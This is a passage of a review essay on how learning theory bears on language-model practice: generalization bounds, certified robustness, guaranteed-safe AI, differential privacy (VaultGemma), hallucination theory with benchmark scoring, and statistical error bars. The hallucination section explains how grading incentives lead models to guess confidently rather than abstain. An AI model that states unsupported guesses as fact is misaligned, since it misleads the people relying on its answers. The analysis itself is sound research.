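The theorem probably doesn't explain these gains. The exact gradient of the SAM objective includes second-order terms, but adding them made the results worse in an initial experiment. SAM also works better when each processor computes its own uphill step on a small part of the batch, whereas the bound concerns the loss on the whole training set. *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022) concludes that the bounds offered to justify SAM formally cannot explain its success, and gives simple examples in which even sharpness on small batches doesn't distinguish models that generalize well from those that don't.

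SAM has had a measured effect, at least for image classifiers. Practice might have been the same without the theorem, because researchers had linked flat minima to generalization since the 1990s without PAC-Bayes. SAM seems to be used on language models only in research. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) combines it with DPO, and *Flat-RLVR* (2026) combines it with training on verifiable rewards. Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were all trained with versions of Adam or Muon. A plausible reason is that SAM's second gradient roughly doubles the computation per step, and a model that sees most of its data only once has less opportunity to overfit.

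### Bounds for real language models

A different line of work keeps the PAC bound and tries to shrink its log |H| term. If a model compresses to a file of L bits, the proof can assign it a 2^(−L) share of the total failure probability, and log |H| becomes L × log 2. The bound then depends on the length of the model's shortest known description instead of the model's raw size.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* to obtain the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. Because they counted each document as one example, they had few examples and had to compress the models so severely that the models generated ungrammatical text.

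Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent. They bounded a different quantity, the model's average error when each next token is redrawn from its true distribution and the text before it stays the same. The differences between actual and expected errors then form a martingale difference sequence, in which each term averages zero given everything earlier. Azuma's inequality bounds the average of such a sequence, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent draws. The guarantee covers only contexts that occur in the dataset.

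With 1.2 trillion tokens and parameters rounded to two bits each, they obtained guarantees for Meta's Llama 2 models:

| Model | Guaranteed limit on next-token error |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% |
| Random guessing | 99.99% |

These bounds are far from vacuous, but they rank the models in the wrong order. At two bits per parameter, the complexity term adds about 6 points for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. The largest model fits the text better, but not by enough to offset its larger complexity term, so a developer who chose the model with the best bound would release the 7-billion-parameter one. The bounds are also worse for the versions of Llama 2 that Meta tuned for conversation, because that tuning makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

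Later work fixed the ordering, at least for compute-optimal models. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) proved a bound whose main term grows in proportion to the compressed size per token instead of its square root, which is better when that number is small. On the open Pythia models, the bound improved as the models grew. In the paper's worked example, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and three bits per parameter, the true loss exceeds the training loss of about 2 by at most 1.8. Random guessing gives a loss of about 11, so the bound is informative. But by the fitted scaling law, Chinchilla's loss was only 0.05 lower than Gopher's, so a bound with 1.8 of slack can't show which of two such models is better.

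*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) compresses a model by encoding its training process instead of its finished parameters. A student model generates random batches of text, and a teacher model that trains on real data selects one. The student trains on that batch, and the compressed file records only which batch the teacher selected. Anyone with the file and the starting random seed can repeat the process and get the same student. When the teacher and student agree closely, almost any batch will do, so recording the choice takes few bits. The number of bits per selected batch is roughly the KL divergence between the two models.

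The length of this file doesn't depend on the number of parameters. For compute-optimal language models, it is about one bit per parameter, and less for larger models. The resulting bounds are the tightest so far for models with around a billion parameters, tighter even than those from a hypothetical four-bit compression with no loss of accuracy. They also correctly predict that a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens will start to overfit, with the best guarantee after about one pass. However, the guarantee applies to the student, not the original model, and obtaining it from scratch takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training.

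No developer is known to use any of these bounds to choose a language model or decide whether to release it, and their inventors don't suggest doing so. Finzi and colleagues say they focus on understanding algorithms rather than changing them, and Qiu and colleagues leave what their bounds imply for training to future work. For evaluation, a held-out test is easier to run and far more precise than the bounds. A bound could be more useful where fresh test data are scarce. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) derives non-vacuous bounds for automatically optimized prompts. There are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the simple PAC bound guarantees a generalization gap of at most 34 points with 1,000 examples and is vacuous with 100. Giving plausible prompts more weight in advance lowers this limit.

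By the three tests, PAC and PAC-Bayes bounds have had no practical effect as guarantees for language models, and no published training recipe depends on them. They have helped explain why large models generalize, and a related proof that pretrained models must sometimes err has figured in the debate over hallucination.

### Certified robustness

Another kind of guarantee concerns a single input. An attacker can often change an image slightly, so that a person sees no difference, and make a classifier give the wrong answer. Randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter put in its standard form in 2019, provides a certificate that no sufficiently small change will do this. The classifier looks at many copies of the image, each with random noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value, and returns the most common answer. If that answer wins with probability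 p above one half, no change shorter than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and length means the square root of the sum of squared changes.

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 1.16. For a color image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, an attacker reaches that radius by changing every value by 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The original experiments used 100,000 noisy copies to certify each image.

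The certificate doesn't carry over to open-ended text. Nobody can add a little noise to a word, and changing a single word can reverse the meaning of a request. A chatbot also has too many possible responses for a majority vote. Researchers have certified yes-or-no safety filters against a limited number of inserted tokens, but people who try to misuse a chatbot usually rewrite the whole request.

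### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a much more ambitious kind of guarantee. Its framework combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI system will meet the specification, or will fail to with at most a stated probability. The world model is the hardest part. A proof about a power grid's behavior is only as good as the equations that describe the grid, and no one has comparable equations for how people respond to a chatbot's advice.

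Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had begun funding this idea the same year through its Safeguarded AI program, directed by Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that frontier AI could do useful work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper."

The program has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped a competition to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because the capabilities the team would have developed seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work into tools for mathematical modeling and verification. She adds that international agreement on a gatekeeper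 has become less likely. ARIA also canceled a planned call for projects in physical industries and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program has £59 million, of which £22 million supports eight projects that test whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. The program is due to end in 2027.

The new goal is more modest in one respect, because the proofs mostly concern what AI systems produce, such as code, rather than how the systems will behave. It is also more realistic, because engineers had already proved properties of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which withstood sustained attacks in tests for the US defense research agency DARPA. Such proofs have been very laborious for large programs, and AI could reduce that labor. People would still have to check the specifications, and Ammann writes that trust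 will increasingly depend on them. So far, the guaranteed-safety framework has had no documented effect on how developers train or evaluate frontier models.

### The definition of differential privacy

Language models can memorize parts of their training data and repeat them word for word, including personal information. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, limits how much any one record can affect the outcome of a computation. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outcomes,

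P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S) + δ

An outcome here is a trained model, and S might be the set of models that reveal a particular secret. A smaller ε means more privacy, and δ is a small extra probability that allows for rare failures.

With ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4. Leaving δ aside, someone who starts out 50% confident that a record was in the training data can become at most 88% confident. The protection against memorization is strong. If a record contains a random ten-digit account number, a model trained without that record would produce the number by luck about once in ten billion tries. Adding the record can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in ten billion, plus δ, so an attacker with the finished model would learn almost nothing about the number.

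The definition makes no assumptions about the data, the model or the attacker, but the protection it gives depends heavily on what counts as a record. If the same secret appears in seven records and ε = 2 for each, the definition alone limits their combined effect only to a factor of e^14, or about 1.2 million.

### DP-SGD

Developers usually achieve differential privacy with DP-SGD, an algorithm that Martín Abadi and colleagues at Google published in 2016. It changes ordinary training as follows:

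1. Draw a batch at random, including each example with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example, and shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length c to exactly c. This step, called clipping, limits how much any one example can contribute.
3. Add up the gradients, add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ × c to every coordinate, divide by the expected batch size, and update the model.
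4. Keep an account of the total privacy loss over all steps, and stop before it exceeds the chosen ε and δ.

Adding noise to the sum of the gradients hides whether any one example was present. If each example's gradient has length at most c, removing one example shifts the sum by no more than c, and an observer can't reliably tell that shift from noise of a similar size. Random batches provide further protection, because an example that isn't in the batch reveals nothing at that step. Training can take many thousands of steps, and adding up a separate ε for each would give a needlessly large total, so modern methods track the whole distribution of the privacy loss.

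Large batches are essential. In a model with a billion parameters and σ = 0.61, the noise in any one coordinate is small, but the noise vector across all coordinates has length about 19,000c. With a batch of 500 examples, the true gradient sum can't be longer than 500c, so the noise would be far larger. With 500,000 examples the sum can reach 500,000c, although it will be much shorter in practice because the examples' gradients point in different directions.

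### VaultGemma

Google's report *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a one-billion-parameter model that the company pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. It was the largest open-weight language model pretrained this way at the time. The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) for each sequence of 1,024 tokens.

The guarantee protects individual sequences rather than people, and one person's writing may fill many sequences. Google's data mixture also included some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as a separate record. A fact that appears on hundreds of web pages has essentially no protection, which is desirable for the capital of France but not for a widely copied home address.

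The team planned the run with a scaling law that includes model size, training length, and the ratio of noise to batch size. For each setting, they trained seven models with different learning rates and fitted a parabola to find the best rate. They also fitted a curve of the form E + A/T^α, modeled on the Chinchilla formula, to runs with different numbers of steps T. The law predicted the final loss to within 1%.

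The plan was very different from a compute-optimal one. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, or about 53 trillion tokens counting repeats. That is some 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. To afford such batches, the team shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens. The resulting model performs at about the level of non-private models from five years earlier:

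| Benchmark (% correct) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Privacy doesn't account for all of the gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used the older data and recipe of Gemma 2. But the loss of factual knowledge is expected, because an algorithm that limits the effect of any one sequence treats a private detail the same way as a fact that only a few documents mention. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the accuracy of statements that the same three models wrote. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 and 28% for GPT-2. On science topics, it scored 40%, barely above GPT-2's 39%, while Gemma 3 scored 50%.

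Google also tested VaultGemma for memorization by giving it 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checking whether it continued with the next 50. It never reproduced them, even approximately, while every other Gemma model did so at a detectable rate.

### Deployment and the reasons for it

Differential privacy is used in products, mostly in models much smaller than VaultGemma. Zheng Xu and colleagues at Google reported in 2023 that all the next-word prediction neural networks in Gboard, the company's phone keyboard, had differential privacy guarantees, and that future ones would need them too. They used a method related to DP-SGD that doesn't depend on random batches, which are hard to arrange when the data stay on people's phones. Outside AI, the US Census Bureau used differential privacy to publish the results of the 2020 census.

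No leading laboratory is known to have trained a frontier model this way, and the obvious reason is the loss of quality. A developer can instead apply DP-SGD only in fine-tuning, which is far cheaper, but the VaultGemma team warns that this protects only the fine-tuning data and that anything the model memorized in pretraining could still be extracted.

Still, differential privacy passes all three tests where developers do use it. The VaultGemma report gives the algorithm, its settings and the resulting guarantee. Google measured the loss in quality and detected no memorization, although it did not compare the model with one trained the same way without the noise. There is an unusually strong case that practice would have been different without the theory. Engineers might have clipped gradients anyway, since that also stabilizes training. But no one would learn by trial and error to clip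 each example's gradient separately and add noise, because this makes the model worse by every ordinary measure. Only the theorem gives a reason to do it, and only the privacy accounting shows how much noise is enough.

The PAC bound offered no such procedure, because its size depends on the complexity of the trained network and on how independent the data are, and a developer can't easily set either. The proof in differential privacy relies on noise that the developer adds, whose distribution is known exactly, so it holds however complex the network is. The developer chooses ε, uses privacy accounting to convert it into a noise level, and uses a scaling law to predict how much the loss will increase. A developer can also set ρ in SAM, but doing so doesn't guarantee any particular error rate.

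A held-out test measures generalization directly, so a loose guarantee adds little to it, but no such test exists for privacy. Google's million samples covered only a tiny fraction of the training data and one method of extraction, so finding nothing doesn't rule out that a better attack would recover some other passage. A hospital or keyboard maker responsible for every record needs a guarantee that covers all of them, and at present only a proof can provide one.

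## Hallucination bounds and the scoring of wrong answers

A result from learning theory about hallucinations, the plausible but false statements that language models produce, has had some influence on a widely read leaderboard. Theorists proved that pretraining must produce some hallucinations, and then argued that they persist after post-training because most benchmarks reward guessing.

### Facts that appear only once

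Kalai and Vempala proved the original bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), presented at the theory conference STOC in 2024. The bound covers arbitrary facts, meaning those that no rule can predict from other facts, such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. The setting is deliberately favorable to the model, in that the training data contain no errors, each document states at most one such fact, and the model writes without a prompt.

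The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose 1,000 documents each give someone's birthday, and 200 of them concern people who appear in no other document. A document picked at random has exactly a 20% chance of containing a fact that is missing from the other 999. A new document from the same source should therefore contain an unseen fact about 20% of the time.

A model that imitates the source well will also state unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. But nothing in its training data shows which of them are true, and each person has 364 false birthdays and only one true one. Nearly all of that 20% will therefore be false. With probability at least 99% over the choice of training data, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

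hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

where F is the number of true facts, H the number of plausible false ones and n the number of documents. Miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those of the source. The bound also assumes that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

The factor of 300 makes this version of the bound vacuous for birthdays, because 300/364 is 0.82 and the share of facts seen once is rarely that high. It works better for facts like the one about the sandwich, which have far more false versions than true ones.

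### From judging statements to generating them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to prompts, to responses such as "I don't know" and to errors of every kind. They compared generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Half of the examples in this judging task are valid statements from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn at random. Any language model can serve as a judge if one accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The theorem is then

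model's error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − V/E − δ

where V is the number of valid statements. To find δ, add up the probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts, do the same with their true probabilities, and take the difference.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each false statement the judge accepts makes up 1/(2E) of the judging task, but the model generates it with probability above 1/E. These mistakes therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's.

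When the judge rejects true statements, twice their share of the task equals the total probability that the true distribution gives to rejected statements. The model gives rejected statements a total probability within δ of that number. At most V/E of the model's total can go to true statements, since there are only V true statements and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most 1/E. The rest goes to false statements. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

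With prompts, V and E count the possible answers to a single question. Suppose that 20% of the questions in a birthday quiz are about people missing from the training data. The model answers the other questions correctly and spreads its guesses for the missing people evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the true dates, which make up 10% of the judging task. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

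Kalai and colleagues combine this theorem with Turing's estimate and illustrate the result with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full bound subtracts 2/E, δ and a sampling term of (35 + 6 log N)/√N from that 20%, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed error rate is 18.0% with 100 million examples and 7.7% with a million, and the bound is vacuous with 10,000. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to 20%, so the bound can't be raised by much.

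Facts that appear once are only one source of error. When asked ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK," DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 every time. The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than separate letters, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and got it right. Kalai and colleagues treat V3's error as a case of a poor model, which the general theorem covers but the birthday result does not.

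The birthday result doesn't explain invented references, which are among the errors that made hallucination a public issue. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles should appear many times in the training data, and by the singleton argument there is no statistical reason for models to get them wrong. Kalai and colleagues suggest, reasonably, that here too the model is a poor way of storing the information and that a database of titles would be more reliable.

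### Calibration and abstention

The bound applies to base models because pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose we multiply the probability of every accepted statement by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. At s = 1, the slope of the pretraining loss with respect to s has magnitude δ. If δ is not zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training can still improve the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 report found that the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. This fits the explanation, although Kalai and Vempala point out that their theorem uses a different kind of calibration.

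A model can avoid the bound by abstaining, which makes δ large. If the model in the birthday quiz says "I don't know" whenever the person is missing from its data, its error rate is zero and δ is 20%, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must make any errors. Kalai and colleagues describe an even simpler system that never hallucinates. It answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic and otherwise says that it doesn't know.

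In the theorem, a "calibrated" model produces statements roughly as often as its source does. Evaluators more often use the word for a model that answers when it is likely to be right and abstains otherwise. Post-training can make a model better at this while worsening its calibration in the theorem's sense.

Abstaining helps less in other impossibility results. Ziwei Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable because, for any computable model, there is a computable set of correct answers that it must sometimes get wrong. They count every response other than the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know." Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and later Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, studied a tradeoff between validity and breadth. For many classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements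 or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. Abstaining is roughly equivalent to accepting less breadth. None of these results has a documented effect on training or evaluation.

*Innovation* (2026), a later paper that adopts the original framework, explains that the framework defines a fact as any statement that the source of the documents could produce. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that is missing from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, and a false statement that appears there does not. This definition does little harm to a lower bound that assumes error-free data, but it makes the theorem's hallucination rate different from the error rate that a benchmark measures.

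### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Developers use post-training partly to remove hallucinations, and the theorem about base models doesn't explain why some survive it. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to how evaluators score answers. Suppose a benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability p of being correct earns p points on average, and abstaining earns 0. If the model has finitely many possible answers and one of them is correct, at least one must have p above zero, so abstaining is never the best choice. For example, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

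A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, answering earns p − L × (1 − p) on average. This is above zero only if

p > L / (1 + L)

so the right-hand side is the confidence threshold t at which a model should start to answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Average score of a guess with a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
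| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

An evaluator can create the same incentives without negative scores by giving t points for an abstention, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty or reward in the question, and later called this an "open rubric." The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym does less harm than one about how many people an elevator can hold. When the question states the scoring rule, a single model can do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it abstains.

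"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, grade answers as either right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but "I don't know" could score lower under its instructions than a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

The same proof applies to training rewards. A verifiable reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for everything else gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so reinforcement learning would favor guessing even if every public benchmark penalized wrong guesses. Kalai and colleagues emphasize benchmarks because developers use the scores throughout development to choose data, architectures and algorithms. Their reasoning is plausible, but they have not measured how much guessing comes from benchmarks and how much from rewards. In 2025, Mehul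 Damani and colleagues proposed changing the reward so that a model also learns to report how uncertain it is.

### The SimpleQA experiment

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested whether different scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucination. They ran four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the method, a model answers each question twice and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it abstains.

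The table gives average scores without the method and then with it:

| Model | Rule unstated, no penalty | Rule unstated, penalty 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
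| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the method lowers every model's score, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to leave it out. With a penalty of 1, the method raises every score whether or not the question states the rule, so the penalty alone is enough to reverse the incentive.

Stating the rule also makes models more careful even without the method. For example, GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rises from 0.05 to 0.18. Stating the rule removes the conflict with accuracy too, because a model can guess when instructed to. The small gains in the "rule stated, no penalty" column don't show that checking for agreement improves accuracy. Abstaining would be pointless there, so the team used a different method in which the model picks the better of its two answers.

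With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero when they answered without the method, even though the penalty was stated in the questions. They would have scored higher by abstaining from every question.

Accuracy scores can hide large differences in error rates, as two smaller OpenAI models show. On the ordinary version of SimpleQA, o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly and abstained from the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it would score −56 on a scale from −100 to 100, and GPT-5-mini would score −5. When the team told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% compared with 20.2%.

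The experiment measures incentives, and the team didn't train any model under the new rules. The experiment therefore doesn't show that developers would respond to different scores, or that hallucinations would become rarer if they did. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people seldom state a confidence threshold when they question a chatbot, so tests that leave the scoring rule unstated are closer to ordinary use. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out answers that express partial confidence with phrases such as "I would guess."

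### Adoption by Artificial Analysis

OpenAI published a summary of the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), when the first version came out in September 2025. The summary argues that adding a few tests of uncertainty would not be enough, and that the main accuracy-based benchmarks need new scoring.

Two months later the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Models answer without web search, after an instruction that abstaining is better than being wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis now calls it the net score. The company also reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as

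wrong answers / (all responses that are not fully correct)

Only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero, so a model that always abstained would have come fourth. GPT-5 at high effort tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly but had the best net score, 4.8.

Jackson and colleagues cite the hallucination paper several times as their reason for not scoring by accuracy alone. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis added their test, AA-Omniscience, to its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counted for 8% of the Index in June, and one minus the hallucination rate counted for 4%. These weights rose to 10% and 5% in September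 and stayed the same in version 5, which came out in October.

This is only part of what Kalai and colleagues asked for. A penalty for wrong answers now affects a headline score, but the penalty comes from a new benchmark. The Index still scores HLE-Diamond, the revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, by accuracy.

The Index also uses the hallucination rate instead of the net score, so a model can lose points by answering more questions correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and abstains from 20. Its hallucination rate is 20/40, or 50%, and it earns 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 of the 15 points available. If it then answers the 20 skipped questions correctly, all its remaining failures are wrong answers. Its hallucination rate rises to 100% and it earns only 8 points, although its net score rises from 40 to 60.

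### Net scores in system cards

Anthropic also uses a penalty of 1. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes the net score as a primary metric for honesty because it rewards models that abstain instead of guessing. Encouraging the model to reason for longer produced more correct answers, which would have looked like an improvement by accuracy alone, but it also produced more wrong answers and lowered the net score.

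Anthropic kept the net score as a metric for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of that model's system card, describes it as the card's key measure of factual hallucination. On Anthropic's internal set of hard questions, Mythos Preview was correct on 60.1%, unsure on 12.9%, and wrong on the remaining 27%, for a net score of about 33.

The honesty section of the Opus 4.6 card links to AA-Omniscience and two versions of SimpleQA but not to the work of Kalai and colleagues. Writing in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's net score as a recent example of an error penalty. Anthropic may have taken the idea of penalizing errors from their 2025 paper, from one of the linked benchmarks, or from its own earlier work.

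OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors worked, shows less sign of a change. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), a system card for two models, reports the share of claims that contain a factual error and the share of responses with at least one. By these measures, GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant. The measures don't reward guessing, but they don't reward correct answers either, so a model that always abstained would score perfectly. The card's hallucination section reports no abstention rate and no score that combines correct and wrong answers. The card doesn't adopt the scoring that OpenAI's researchers recommended, but one system card can't establish what OpenAI does for every model or in its internal evaluations.

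### Older sources of the idea

Error penalties are much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues trace them to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a recognition system should decline to answer. Several national exams have also deducted points for wrong answers, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Jackson and colleagues credit the formula behind their main score to the 2024 SimpleQA paper, which suggested that evaluators subtract a penalty for each wrong answer.

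Artificial Analysis could have built its test without the hallucination theorem. The argument it took from Kalai and colleagues was the trivial one about grading. The harder theorem, about base models, is not used in any scoring rule or to set any penalty. It may have helped indirectly by drawing attention to the paper and by making hallucination look like a predictable statistical effect that developers could reduce. The paper's new contributions to evaluation were the open rubric and the demand that the main benchmarks change, and Artificial Analysis adopted neither in full. Judging by the timing and the citations, the paper likely hastened the adoption of error penalties, but they would probably have reached leaderboards anyway.

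### Guessing in late 2026

Comparing models before and after the change in scoring is hard because Artificial Analysis also changed the questions. In October 2026 it replaced the original set with 3,000 questions, dropping those that had become too easy and adding new ones. It warns against comparing scores across the two versions. Removing easy questions should affect accuracy more than the hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers, but the new questions could change either.

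On the new set, the order of the leading models depends on whether wrong answers count. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists the three highest net scores. The remaining figures in this table come from the company's published rates or follow from them by arithmetic, so they are approximate:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 11% | 54 |
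| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 46 |

Ranking these models by accuracy would reverse their order. With a penalty of 3, the same responses would score about 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon and near zero for Claude Fable 5.1. However, the models might have abstained more often if the instructions had stated that penalty.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. But Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model on the test, still gave a wrong answer to most of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, more than a year after OpenAI called for scoring that discourages guessing. Argon's result shows that a language model can abstain from most such questions, as the theory allows, but it doesn't show that new scoring rules caused the improvement. Testing that would require training the same model twice, once to maximize accuracy and once with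 a penalty for wrong answers.

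## Statistical theory in the comparison of models

Claude Fable 5.1 was 3 points more accurate than Claude Opus 5.5 on AA-Omniscience. Whether such a gap reflects a real difference between the models or chance depends on how many questions the test has and how closely they are related. Statisticians worked out most of the relevant theory long before language models existed, but evaluators have adopted it unevenly.

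### Error bars on benchmark scores

A benchmark score is an average over the questions that happen to be in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats them as a random sample from an unlimited supply of similar questions, and the score as an estimate of how the model would do on the whole supply. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, then

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

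A score of 70% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.05 points. The true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured score about 95% of the time, so the result is 70% plus or minus 4 points. AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis runs it once per model. The margin on the difference between the two Claude models is therefore about 2.4 points. This means the 3-point gap is probably real, though on a 500-question test it could easily be due to chance.

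The formula assumes that the questions are independent. But reading tests include several questions about one passage, and MGSM, a multilingual math test, consists of the same 250 problems translated into ten languages. If a model always solves either every version of a problem or none, the 2,500 questions provide only as much information as 250. Clustered standard errors correct for this by adding a term for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. When Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic's models, the standard error grew by 10% on one reading test and by 88% on MGSM. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, it tripled, which is equivalent to discarding eight-ninths of the questions.

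Comparing two models on the same questions has the opposite effect. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions. Suppose two models score 70% and 75% on 500 questions. If one ignores the correlation, the margin on the difference is 5.5 points and the lead could be chance. With r = 0.5, the margin is 3.9 points and the lead is statistically significant. The improvement is free, but it requires r, which nobody can work out from two published percentages.

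Test designers can use the same mathematics to work out how many questions they need. In Miller's example, detecting a 3-point difference four times out of five takes 969 questions, but the calculation mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. The example's assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to about 730. Many current tests are far smaller. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which counts for 10% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, has 66 tasks, so the score of a model that passes half of them has a margin of error of up to 12 points. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times, which reduces the error from the model's randomness but not the error from having so few tasks.

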